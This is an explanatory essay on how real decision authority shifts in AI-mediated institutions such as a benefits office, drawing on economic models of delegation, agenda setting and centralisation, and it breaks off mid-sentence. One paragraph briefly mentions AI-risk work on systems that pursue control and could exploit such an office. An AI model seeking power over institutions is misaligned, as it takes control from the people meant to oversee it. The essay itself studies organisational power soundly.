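# How control concentrates in institutions that route decisions through AI

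## The final say on paper and in practice

An AI-mediated institution is an organisation in which an AI system prepares, ranks, makes or carries out a large share of the decisions. Examples include a tax authority that uses a computed score to choose which returns to audit, and a bank that uses one to decide whom to lend to. The rules of these institutions usually still name a person who decides, but that person may not control the outcome. Economists and political scientists were studying this problem in firms, ministries and legislatures long before software had any part in their decisions.

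A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day and employs five reviewers. An AI system processes each application and recommends an outcome. A reviewer signs every decision, which comes to about 200 a day for each reviewer. The office's rules let reviewers overrule any recommendation they think is wrong, so they have the final say on paper, but the AI system may have it in practice.

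### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide as assigned by rules, contracts or job titles, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the formal right. In the paper's example, shareholders have limited control over the board, the board may defer to the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials may exert a great deal of control over the machinery of administration without owning any of it.

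In Aghion and Tirole's model, the gap between having the final say on paper and having it in practice comes from information. A superior and a subordinate have to pick one project, or none, from several that look alike at the start. At least one is bad enough that picking blind is worse than doing nothing. The superior can investigate and learn what every project is worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability with more effort. The subordinate then proposes a project. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not, she accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap enough that an informed proposal is better for her than a blind guess or no project.

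So the superior really decides when she is informed, which happens in a share E of cases. The subordinate decides when he is informed and she is not, which happens in a share (1 − E)e. In the remaining share, (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and they adopt no project.

Suppose the reviewers are the superior and the AI system is the subordinate. The reviewers have time to understand 100 of the day's 1,000 files (E = 0.1), and the system has adequate data on nine files in ten (e = 0.9). The reviewers then decide 100 cases, and the system's recommendation settles 0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 810. On the remaining 90, neither the reviewers nor the system has a sound basis for an answer. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate would admit his ignorance and propose nothing, since a blind pick could hurt him too. Software that must return an outcome for every application recommends one anyway, and a reviewer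 who has not read the files cannot tell these 90 from the 810. She signs them all, so all 1,000 decisions carry a human signature even though the reviewers made only 100 of them.

How much this matters depends on how often the two sides would have made the same choice. Aghion and Tirole call this "congruence" and write it as α, which in the simplest version of their model is the probability that both favour the same project. If α is 0.9 in the benefits office, 81 of the 810 cases each day are decided differently from how a reviewer who knew the file would have decided them.

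The same arithmetic explains why the reviewers may stop looking. Let B be the value of the outcome a reviewer would choose if informed. Before subtracting anyone's effort, the expected value of a decision is EB + (1 − E)eαB, which is 0.829B here. If no human read the files, it would be 0.81B. Both figures count the cases that nobody understands as worth nothing. The gain per unit increase in E is (1 − αe)B, which is 0.55B with a mediocre system (e = 0.5) but only 0.19B when e = 0.9. A better system therefore gains real authority both because its recommendations cover more of the files and because the people above it have less reason to check. Overload and urgency, which Aghion and Tirole treat separately, have the same effect. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents a later version of the model that explicitly includes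 an AI system.

In the model, an uninformed superior loses control completely only because, by assumption, she prefers the subordinate's favourite project to none. If one of the plausible projects would do her real harm, and the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can withhold her signature until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. Similarly, a reviewer with no time to read the whole file could refuse to sign any rejection until the screen shows the income record behind it. The reviewer would then be doing more than rubber-stamping the decision, though still much less than deciding the case.

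The other qualification is that an informed superior may let small matters pass so that her staff keep their initiative, and intervene only in large ones. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she could have overruled her staff and chose not to. A reviewer who reads 200 files and agrees with every recommendation leaves the same record as one who approves them all unread, so the number of overrides (human decisions that depart from the recommendation) cannot by itself show who has real authority.

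### The stages of a decision

In an office, a decision usually goes through a series of steps, and the signature comes late. The model treats this process as a single choice.

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides the decision process into four steps: initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which ones to go ahead with), implementation and monitoring. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) list four functions that can be automated: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Neither list has a separate place for setting the goal or hearing an appeal, and both matter to someone whose claim the office has refused. The full process, including these two steps, can be divided into seven stages.

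| Stage | In the benefits office | What it can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Managers ask for fewer overpayments, or for fewer wrongful refusals | Which way doubtful cases fall |
| Gathering facts | The system collects tax and housing records | Which circumstances can count at all |
| Listing options | The screen offers "grant" and "refuse" | Whether anyone considers a part-payment |
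| Ranking them | The system puts one option on top, with a score | What a hurried reviewer will sign |
| Choosing | A reviewer signs | The formal decision |
| Carrying out | Payment software releases or stops the money | Whether a signed override has any effect |
| Hearing appeals | Another official looks at the complaint, often with the same file and score | Whether an error comes to light |

Having the final say means being able to decide a case even when every other party recommends otherwise, and to have that decision carried out. A reviewer who can type "grant" over a recommended refusal has only the first part of this power if the payment software rejects the entry for lack of a matching code.

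Romer and Rosenthal (1978) developed a theory that applies to the upper rows. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, they studied votes on public spending in which a single body, such as a school board, makes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. Suppose the middle voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes a shortfall and an excess equally, while the board wants as much as it can get. If rejection means spending 80, she will accept anything up to 120. If rejection means 20, she will accept up to 180. The board gains from a fallback that is worse for her, even though it doesn't control the fallback and she votes freely. If the fallback is 100 or more, the board cannot get her to approve spending above it.

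Romer and Rosenthal's voters know exactly what they are approving, so the result does not depend on ignorance. This is what their argument adds to Aghion and Tirole's. A reviewer might read a file and think the applicant should get 500 a month, while the screen shows a proposed award of 400. If her only alternative is to send the case to a manual queue, where it will wait six weeks while the applicant receives nothing, she may well sign the 400. A faster queue or a box for entering her own figure would change that, but more time to read the file would not.

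A proposer gains more power when proposals come in sequence. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. The voters are sophisticated, and the setter cannot commit to later proposals. She still obtains her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, if preferences meet a condition that holds in many realistic settings, such as dividing a budget. The theorem is about legislatures, and it applies better to committees than to a lone reviewer. A proposer facing a group can look for a different majority at each step, but one person with settled preferences will not vote to move away from the outcome she likes best.

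Organisations usually guard against the power of proposers by having different people propose and approve decisions. Fama and Jensen argued that this separation lets large corporations, professional partnerships and non-profits survive when the people running them do not bear most of the financial consequences. Managers initiate and implement decisions, and others ratify and monitor them. In the benefits office, the system proposes, a reviewer approves and the software pays, but the approval is substantive in only about 100 cases out of 1,000. If the office's managers also monitor results through statistics that the same system produces, their monitoring depends on the system they are trying to check, and the separation is almost entirely formal.

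### Where real authority can go

If the reviewers decide 100 cases, real authority over the others can move to at least four places, so it is too simple to say that "the AI" decides them.

The final say can rest with the system's own outputs. Managers approved the system and engineers built it, but for most of the 810 applications, nobody considered whether the applicant should get the money. The system's recommendation became the outcome by default.

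The people who configure the system hold configuration authority, which is the power to set its goals, thresholds, data and permissions. A single change to these settings applies to every later case. Suppose the office grants every application that scores above 0.70, and 40 applications a day fall between 0.70 and 0.75. An analyst who moves the threshold to 0.75 turns 40 recommended grants into refusals every day, or about 10,000 in a working year. Reviewers see only individual files with plausible scores, so they never see a policy change they could object to. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues more generally that AI agents leave organisational power in place but move the main point of leverage to whoever controls an agent's objectives and permission boundaries. The framework is an independent researcher's conceptual proposal and had not yet been tested, but the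 threshold example suggests that the claim is right about at least this kind of system.

Central management can gain real authority too. Aghion and Tirole expect a superior to keep the right to decide on matters she already knows well, since a subordinate's initiative then adds little. Before the system arrived, head office knew almost nothing about individual claims, and local staff decided them with a good deal of freedom. The system shows head office every claim in comparable form, which raises E at the top. Managers can now see which branch grants more claims than the others and tell it to grant fewer. This brings formal and real authority closer together at the centre, but the local reviewer still loses her discretion. This slightly extends Aghion and Tirole's argument, which was not about such systems.

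The supplier's role is the easiest to overlook. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes three levels of control over a commercial language model. The supplier fixes the model's basic dispositions in training, the customer organisation writes the prompts and workflows, and the individual user asks the questions. The customer can adjust everything except what the supplier has fixed. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because the organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits the supplier has set. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, make a related point about chatbots in social roles, where the supplier shapes a relationship that seems to have only two parties.

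Park also tried to measure the constraint. He gave four models 20 business scenarios with two options each, and tested whether a change of circumstances could reverse the recommendation. Two of the four were the same open-weight model before and after alignment, the training by which a vendor fits a model to chosen values. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the new circumstances justified it. The leading commercial models were at least as rigid, but outsiders cannot inspect their training, so the evidence that the vendor's choices cause the rigidity is indirect. The finding does not apply to organisations that run a model themselves and control its alignment. Some of the rigidity is deliberate and welcome, because training a model not to make harmful recommendations uses some of the same limited flexibility that it needs to change a recommendation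 for legitimate reasons.

Several of these parties can hold real authority over the same case, each at a different stage. In the benefits office, the supplier may have limited which recommendations were possible, while head office chose the goal, an analyst set the threshold, and the output decided one claimant's application. Aghion and Tirole mention that you can find out who has real authority in an organisation by seeing whom people try to win over. A claimants' charity that wants fewer wrongful refusals would do better to persuade the analyst than the five reviewers.

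None of these shifts requires an AI system that seeks power. Some of the literature on AI risk concerns systems that might pursue control because it is useful for almost any goal, and such a system could exploit an office like this one. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate's own interests give him a reason to investigate and make his proposals differ from what his superior would want. But software needs no motive to process a file, and its recommendations can differ from a reviewer's because of something as simple as an out-of-date income table. A printed points table would have the same real authority as the AI system if the reviewers signed whatever total it gave.

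## Why decisions collect at the most efficient point

Real authority in an institution can move to a system, an analyst, head office or a supplier, and economists and sociologists have both tried to predict which will gain it. They look at each decision node (a person, office or system through which many of the institution's decisions pass) and ask what it can do that the others could do for themselves only slowly or at great cost.

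### Links and leverage

Suppose a benefits agency has 50 branches that must keep their decisions consistent, so that nobody claims the same housing support in two towns. If every branch deals directly with the other 49, the agency needs 50 × 49 = 2,450 links, counting each direction separately. In general, n units need n(n − 1). If the branches deal only with a central office, 50 connections are enough. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses this comparison to show why a hub makes it easier to gather information and spread a consistent plan.

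The comparison somewhat overstates the hub's advantage, because n(n − 1) counts each pair of branches twice while n counts each connection to the hub once. If each connection is counted once, 50 branches need 1,225 connections without a hub and 50 with one. The difference grows with the number of branches, because a 51st branch needs 50 new connections without a hub and one with it. Email messages take almost no effort to send, so a hub now saves work mostly on things people still have to negotiate and maintain, such as contracts, data-sharing agreements and common definitions of "income".

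The central office, as the hub, also gains leverage over the branches. A branch in a dispute with another branch can withhold only its own records and loses only one of its 49 relationships, whereas the central office can cut a branch off from all 49 at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make this point about contracts, where a hub can enforce its terms by withholding access to the whole network. The central office doesn't need a formal right to command the branches, because a branch that cannot work without the network will usually do as it is told. If the hub is an AI system that holds the shared claimant records, whoever controls its access permissions has the leverage.

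### Hayek's argument from local knowledge

Organisations still leave some decisions to local staff, even though hubs are much more efficient. The classic explanation comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, writing in 1945. He was replying to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek argued that the board could never get that information. Often only particular people in particular places know what matters, and only for a while, such as that a lorry is about to drive home half-empty or that a shop has spare stock that could cover a shortage. This knowledge may be out of date by the time someone has written it down and sent it to the centre, and some of it is impossible to put into words, so Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

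He also thought that even if every report reached the centre, no single mind could work through them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat these as separate obstacles and argue that AI weakens both.

### A model of when the centre wins

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who each run a café. Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so a café's owner decides what to do with it when something unforeseen comes up. The parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds. Each party's share is what it adds to the business, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined (economists call this the Shapley value). People put in more effort when they keep more of the result, so the better ownership arrangement is the one that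 gives stronger incentives overall.

Two numbers drive the result:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. It is the factor by which extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. If λ is 1, there is no gain; if it is 1.5, the effort produces half as much again.
- α (alpha) is what a local manager achieves alone, as a share of what the same effort would produce if she ran her café with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

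The condition for central control follows from the six orders in which headquarters and the two managers can join. Let v be the value of a manager's extra effort when she works with headquarters and only her own café is in use. In two of the six orders she joins last, when all the cafés are already in the business, so it makes no difference who owns them. In one order she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other three she joins before headquarters and has to work without it.

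If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λv/6, because without a café she can produce nothing alone. If she owns her café, it is v/6 + αv/2. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' own incentives are at least as strong when it owns everything, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. With α = 0.2, the condition requires coordination to make effort more than 60 per cent more productive. Central ownership can also produce more below that threshold if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

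Hayek's objection changes the answer. Suppose a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, and nobody can take that knowledge from her. When headquarters works with one manager, the other café adds nothing even if headquarters owns it, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership takes away each manager's fallback without giving headquarters any extra incentive. Local ownership is therefore always better, however large the gains from coordination.

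AI's first effect in the model is to let headquarters copy local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to digitised records, know-how that systems infer from transcripts and sensor data, and patterns in data that no person had noticed. Once this knowledge can be transferred along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

AI's other effect is on the number of units that headquarters can handle. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can process K of their units, the sufficient condition becomes

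λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The factor N/K raises the threshold when headquarters owns more units than it can process, because the units it cannot process gain nothing from coordination. With N = K = 2, the formula gives 1 + 3α again. The table shows the threshold for 100 units when local managers can do little alone (α = 0.2) and when they can do a lot (α = 0.8).

| Units the centre can process (K) | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.8 |
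|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

At K = 20 and α = 0.2, coordination would have to make effort six times as productive, which few businesses could hope for. At K = 100, with the same cafés and managers, a gain of just over 20 per cent is enough.

### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's assumptions favour the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rule out any deal between two managers that excludes headquarters, so its position as the hub is built in from the start. They also apply the same λ whether the centre coordinates two units or 200, an assumption they call quite strong.

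The model also compares only full ownership by headquarters with full ownership by the managers. A real headquarters that can process 20 units could take over those 20 and leave the other 80 alone. It could also choose by type of decision, which is probably the most useful way to apply the model inside an institution. In the benefits agency, checking whether two branches are paying rent for the same address is worth little unless someone compares all the branches, and the data are already digital. So λ is high, α is low and copying is easy. Judging whether a claimant can climb her own stairs depends on a home visit, and information from other towns doesn't help. Duplicate-rent decisions should therefore move to the centre early, while decisions that depend on home visits should move late or never.

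Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list other reasons why some decisions might stay local. Software trained on past records does badly on rare cases, for which it has few examples. Distance still matters when a decision has to be fast. A signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must steer itself. The law can require a human decision-maker, and people may want a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the purely technical exceptions to cover a shrinking part of the economy.

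The model also does not fully fit the benefits office in the previous section. It covers ownership, a formal right that the parties agree to allocate in the way that makes the total larger. In the office, real authority moved without any such agreement. The model can show where an institution would gain from moving control, but not whether the institution will acknowledge the move.

An arrangement that produces more in total can also leave one party with none of the surplus. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example with a wholesaler and a local retailer. At first only the retailer knows what local customers want, so the two split the revenue equally, and both put in less effort than would be best for the pair. Then sensors and predictive software give the wholesaler the same knowledge. It no longer has to bargain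 and can hire the retailer for exactly the amount of work it wants, paying her just enough to make the work worthwhile.

In figures scaled to whole numbers, revenue doubles from 8 to 16, and the surplus after the cost of effort rises from 6 to 8. The wholesaler's share of that surplus rises from 3 to 8, while the retailer's falls from 3 to 0. The retailer receives the same payment as before but works twice as hard. The new arrangement is more efficient, but a retailer who foresaw this would have good reason not to install the sensors. Local staff whose notes and phone calls will train a system are in a similar position, though they usually have less choice.

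### How influence grows without anyone deciding to move it

*Organizations* (1958), by James March and Herbert Simon, describes how someone can gain influence while the organisation chart stays the same. When a person draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion, the recipients cannot easily check it. They mostly have to accept it, and the doubts that the evidence would have raised disappear. March and Simon called this "uncertainty absorption". It gives influence to whoever does the summarising, even if that person is junior and has no right to decide anything.

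An AI system may reduce every case file to a single score. A 60-page file might contain two payslips that contradict each other, but the reviewer sees only a score of 0.62. A written summary can also leave out the contradiction, and this can be harder to notice because the summary reads as if the evidence were still there. A reviewer who can open the payslips from the summary screen, and has time to, depends much less on the summary.

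In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), David Hickson and colleagues gave three conditions that make a department more powerful than others of the same rank. It copes with uncertainty on behalf of other departments. It is central, meaning that many departments rely on its work and would soon feel it if the work stopped. And it is hard to replace. Facing uncertainty doesn't give a department power unless it can cope with that uncertainty. A sales team that can predict demand, for example, has a forecast that everyone else needs.

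All three conditions can apply to software. The benefits office's system produces an answer for files that nobody has time to understand, every application passes through it, and if it stops in the morning, the reviewers are far behind by lunchtime. How hard it is to replace depends largely on the supplier and the contract. Replaceability, meaning how quickly and cheaply an institution could do without a given system or supplier, can be the condition that matters most. An office that could switch to another system next week would still depend on having a system, but not on this particular one.

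On this account, copying local knowledge weakens a local manager's position in two ways. Other people can now cope with the uncertainty that she used to handle for them, and she becomes easier to replace. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would predict something similar because her bargaining power falls. The accounts differ more about the centre. In the economic model, headquarters gains control because coordination is valuable. Hickson and colleagues' conditions could also give power to a node that coordinates nothing useful, provided that the work stops without it, such as a badly designed approval system that every purchase must pass through.

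### What happened in firms

Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, moved most of its shop managers' decisions into software in the 1980s. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the headquarters system used forecasts of customer traffic to determine when each shop should mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". The shops still had managers and staff to do the work, but they made few of the decisions themselves.

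In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could then see each product's sales in real time. By 1991 its Retail Link system was generating replenishment orders for individual stores, and category managers at headquarters chose which items each store stocked and how many. Headquarters now had detailed information about what local people bought at every store, something store managers may once have known best, and it could negotiate with manufacturers on behalf of all the stores.

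Both cases fit the model well, but they may not be typical. Chains of similar shops would be expected to gain a lot from coordination, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig chose these two as striking examples of centralisation. They also report rising concentration in American industries, especially where firms spend heavily on information technology. That evidence is about firm size, and a large firm can still leave many decisions to its branches.

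*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) was a broader test, and its results were more mixed. It starts with the example of ambassadors, who once decided on war and peace because they could not consult their governments in time. Faster communication made them more like spokesmen. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because the information is available where they work.

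Their theory explains the difference by how easily a worker can learn to solve a problem herself and how easily she can ask someone above her. She learns more and makes more decisions when learning gets easier, but she asks more often and leaves the decision to her superior when asking gets easier. Computerisation can therefore move decisions to workers or to their superiors, depending on whether it makes learning or asking easier by a larger amount.

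Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers telephoned plant managers in 2006 and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The researchers matched the answers to separate records of which technologies the firms used:

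- Enterprise resource planning, software that joins up a company's data on orders, stock, staff and finance, went with more autonomy for plant managers.
- Computer-aided design and manufacturing went with more autonomy for production workers, who could solve more problems on the spot.
- Intranets, the company's internal data connections, went with less autonomy for plant managers. The estimate for workers also pointed towards less autonomy, but it was too uncertain to tell from zero.

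The effects were not large. If the share of firms with planning software rose by about 20 percentage points, the average plant manager's autonomy would rise by 0.038 standard deviations, and a similar rise in the share with intranets would lower it by 0.040. Bloom and colleagues still consider this substantial, because the share of graduates would have to rise by 38 per cent to change autonomy by as much.

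These are correlations, and firms that already trust their plant managers might be more willing to buy them planning software. To deal with this, the researchers used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading supplier, SAP, has its headquarters. Firms nearby were more likely to have the software, presumably for reasons unrelated to how they treated their managers. The researchers still found an effect on autonomy, but the new estimate was so much larger than the simple correlation that its size deserves little confidence.

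Bloom and colleagues also checked whether coordination, the force behind λ, could explain their pattern. If it did, the effects should have differed in firms that operate in several countries or industries, or whose headquarters is on another site, but they found no such difference. Coordination may still matter a great deal in firms, as they point out, but it does not seem to be why these technologies moved decisions.

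An AI system can resemble either kind of technology. If it answers a branch officer's questions about an unusual disability claim, it helps her decide the claim herself, as diagnostic information helped the nurse. If it sends head office a summary of each of her cases, it makes it easier for head office to decide them, and her position is closer to the ambassador's. The same product can do both, so knowing that an institution has "adopted AI" isn't enough to predict whether decisions will move toward the branch or toward head office.

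Predictive analytics, the use of statistical models to forecast demand, failures or performance, is closer to today's AI systems than an intranet is. The Kenan Institute's *Increased use of predictive analytics is re-shaping the factory floor* summarises research by the accounting scholars Eva Labro, Mark Lang and James Omartian on more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants that used more predictive analytics became more efficient and more centralised in their decision-making. The study looked directly at delegation and found that heavier use went with fewer decision rights for local managers, more central control over data gathering and smaller managerial payrolls. This is the best evidence here for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction, but it too shows only an association, and it covers only forecasting tools in factories.

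### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have much better data on who uses AI, but use is not the same as control. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined over 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. The researchers are OpenAI employees or worked for the company as paid contractors. Workers across job types and levels of seniority used it, and early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones.

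A survey of more than 30,000 American employees seems to show the reverse. Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, reports that by early 2026 a little over 40 per cent of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among staff who manage nobody. The two findings can both be true because Makridis counted frequent users at each level across firms of all kinds, while Chatterji and colleagues measured how intensively people use one product in firms that pay for it.

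How often people use AI does not show who makes the decisions. A junior employee who sends 50 messages a day may be making decisions that used to go to her manager, or drafting documents for a manager who decides as before. A director who asks for one summary a week may use it to overrule a whole department. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that AI spreads through American firms from both the top and the bottom. Some employees use it where the firm has not adopted it, and some firms adopt it without use by individual workers. This finding describes how AI enters firms, and where employees adopt it first, people above them could still take control later.

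Research on new companies comes closer to the question. Chatterji and colleagues cite work by Kim and Koning (2026), who found that start-ups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms. Having fewer layers of management may give employees more freedom, or the founder may use software to supervise all of them directly.

### Goldfarb's reply

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He accepts that AI could concentrate control but argues that it could equally disperse it.

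His first argument is that AI can also move knowledge outwards, from headquarters to local outlets. In a franchise, headquarters often has knowledge that local managers lack, the reverse of the case Brynjolfsson and Hitzig imagine. Its skills in marketing and supply chains are hard to write down, while the franchise manual already spells out much of what the local outlet does. If AI can copy knowledge that people cannot put into words, it can copy headquarters' knowledge too. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand and plan stock as well as a chain does, and might not need the chain.

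Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that the reasoning can lead to this conclusion. They think the centre still has the advantage where units depend heavily on one another, because even a restaurant with excellent forecasts cannot coordinate a hundred others.

Goldfarb also argues that AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a large organisation. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. In the model, this raises α. In the table above, moving α from 0.2 to 0.8 with K = 100 raises the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8. This makes central control harder, but the effect is limited. Since α cannot exceed 1, raising it can at most roughly double the threshold, whereas raising K from 20 to 100 divides the threshold by five. If both changes happen together, the threshold falls from 6.0 to 1.8, so the centre still gains.

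Goldfarb's example of online platforms is a better argument for his side. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify provide small sellers with logistics, payments and analytics, while thousands of separate businesses decide what to sell. The sellers get much of the benefit of coordination without giving up ownership. This undermines the model's use of λ, which assumes that only central ownership can provide coordination. If independent units can coordinate through shared software, λ for central ownership falls towards 1, and no amount of processing capacity makes it worth taking them over.

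The platform is still a hub. A seller who decides everything about her shop can lose access to her customers if the platform suspends her account. The platform therefore keeps the leverage described at the start of this section, even though sellers own their shops and make the daily decisions.

Goldfarb also argues that access to AI will spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and by late 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. He says this spread depends on competition between developers and on whether regulation leaves room for open models. He doesn't assume that dispersal is good, since it would give more people tools for cyberattacks and misinformation. Widespread access matters less inside a single institution, because only head office has the pooled records, even if everyone has a chatbot.

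Ide and Talamàs (2025) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that part of this dispute depends on what an AI system may do without a person. In their model of firms, AI that can only advise most benefits the least knowledgeable people, who can now solve problems without asking an expert. AI that can also carry out work by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can apply their expertise through many cheap copies of it. Total output is higher when the AI is autonomous. The model is about income rather than authority, but it gives some reason to expect Goldfarb's outcome where AI advises front-line staff, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's where it replaces them.

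### Observations that would decide between them

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call for research on whether AI adoption within firms predicts a shift in decision-making authority. The two views make different predictions, and an institution can check most of them in its own records.

| What to observe | If control moves to the centre | If control moves outwards |
|---|---|---|
| What local staff can approve without asking | The limits fall after the system arrives | The limits rise |
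| Disagreements between local staff and the system | The system's answer stands unless head office grants an exception | The local answer stands |
| Access to pooled data | Head office sees every unit, and each unit sees only itself | Any unit can query all the data |
| A unit that leaves the network | It loses the tools and records it needs to function | It takes them along or buys equivalents |
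| Which decisions move | Those with large gains from coordination and easily copied data | Those that used to need an expert at head office |

When centralisation is measured matters as much as how it is measured. *More than plug and play* (2026) reports that among British firms with several sites, those that leave product development to local units are more likely to adopt AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could therefore show that AI goes with decentralisation even if every adopter had become more centralised since adopting it. It is more useful to compare the same decisions before and after the system arrived, ideally alongside similar units that did not get it.

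*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that such a study record how many decisions each supervisor makes, how long each review takes, how many people report to each supervisor, and how hard the work is. Difficulty matters because firms may send harder cases to their best supervisors once software handles the easy ones. Those supervisors would then review fewer cases and spend longer on each, whether or not anyone's authority had changed.

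Even good data may not show that one side gained control overall, because control over cases and control over settings can move in opposite directions. Suppose a branch officer can now settle disability claims that she used to send to a specialist at head office, using a system whose thresholds head office sets. In a survey like the one Bloom and colleagues used, she would truthfully report more autonomy. But head office would also have gained configuration authority over the claims in all 50 branches, which it did not have when the specialists and branch officers used their own judgement.

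## Choosing whether the AI system or a person decides

For each kind of decision, an institution can specify in advance whether the AI system or a person decides, and what the other contributes. Four arrangements cover most of the possibilities, and they differ mainly in how they use staff time.

In the benefits office, five reviewers working eight hours each have 2,400 minutes a day between them, enough to understand 100 files at 24 minutes each. Suppose the system recommends granting 700 of the day's 1,000 applications and refusing 300, and that one in five refused applicants would appeal.

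| Arrangement | Files that reach a person each day | Minutes for each | Errors most likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides and people hear appeals | 60 | 40 | Wrongful grants, and wrongful refusals that nobody appeals |
| The system recommends and a person decides | 1,000 | 2.4 | Any error that takes more than a glance to find |
| A person decides first, then sees the recommendation | 100, with 900 left waiting | 24 | Few, but most applicants get no answer that day |
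| The system may approve, but only a person may refuse | 300 | 8 | Wrongful grants |

### What speaks for each arrangement

Letting the system decide and having people hear appeals is the only arrangement here that gives reviewers more time than they need. Sixty appeals at 24 minutes each take 1,440 minutes, which leaves enough time to read 40 uncontested decisions picked at random. The arrangement suits decisions like parking fines, where the people affected will notice a mistake, can easily complain and lose little while they wait. It works badly when people don't understand why they lost or assume the computer must be right. Appeals also rarely reveal overpayments, because hardly anyone contests a decision that gives them too much money.

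When the system recommends and a person decides, the institution can use knowledge that isn't in the data. Athey and colleagues give the examples of a driver who can handle unusual roadworks and a hiring manager who notices something about an applicant that the CV leaves out. This arrangement also requires the least formal change, since the same official signs as before. Its weakness is the short review time of 2.4 minutes. An institution can test whether reviewers catch errors in that time.

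If the person decides first, the office gets two independent opinions, so a disagreement is a good reason to re-examine the case. However, someone has to work through the whole file. An office could reserve this arrangement for its most serious cases, such as ending a disability pension, or use it on a random sample to measure how often reviewers and the system disagree.

The last arrangement makes sense when one kind of error is much worse than the other. A family wrongly refused help can lose its home, while a wrongful grant costs the office money that it may be able to recover. For a firearms licence, wrongful approval is the worse error, so the rule should let the software refuse applicants but let only a person approve them.

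Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, give a more general reason for placing people according to the type of error. Without good predictions, people default to a safe action over a risky one, and human judgement is useful for spotting hidden opportunities in the risky one. Good predictions make the risky action the default more often, so judgement about hidden costs becomes more valuable and judgement about hidden opportunities less so. In the benefits office, this suggests putting reviewers where a confident recommendation could do damage that the data do not show, such as refusing somebody about to be evicted.

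A rule that only people may refuse claims is easy to get around by accident. A system that awards 400 a month to someone entitled to 500 has refused a fifth of the claim. A system that keeps asking for another document has also refused the claim, even though it never issues a formal refusal. Both cases need to count as refusals and go to a person. Even then, a reviewer with eight minutes per file has only a third of the time needed to understand it.

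### Why people put in less effort as the system improves

These figures are based on a fixed level of effort by the reviewers. In Athey and colleagues' model, which adapts Aghion and Tirole's, effort depends on how good the system is and on who holds formal authority. The model has a principal (such as the head of an agency), a human agent who works for her, and an AI system. The first section treated the reviewers as the superior and the system as the subordinate, but here the reviewer is the subordinate and the system investigates for the principal.

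As in Aghion and Tirole's model, they face several options that look alike at the start:

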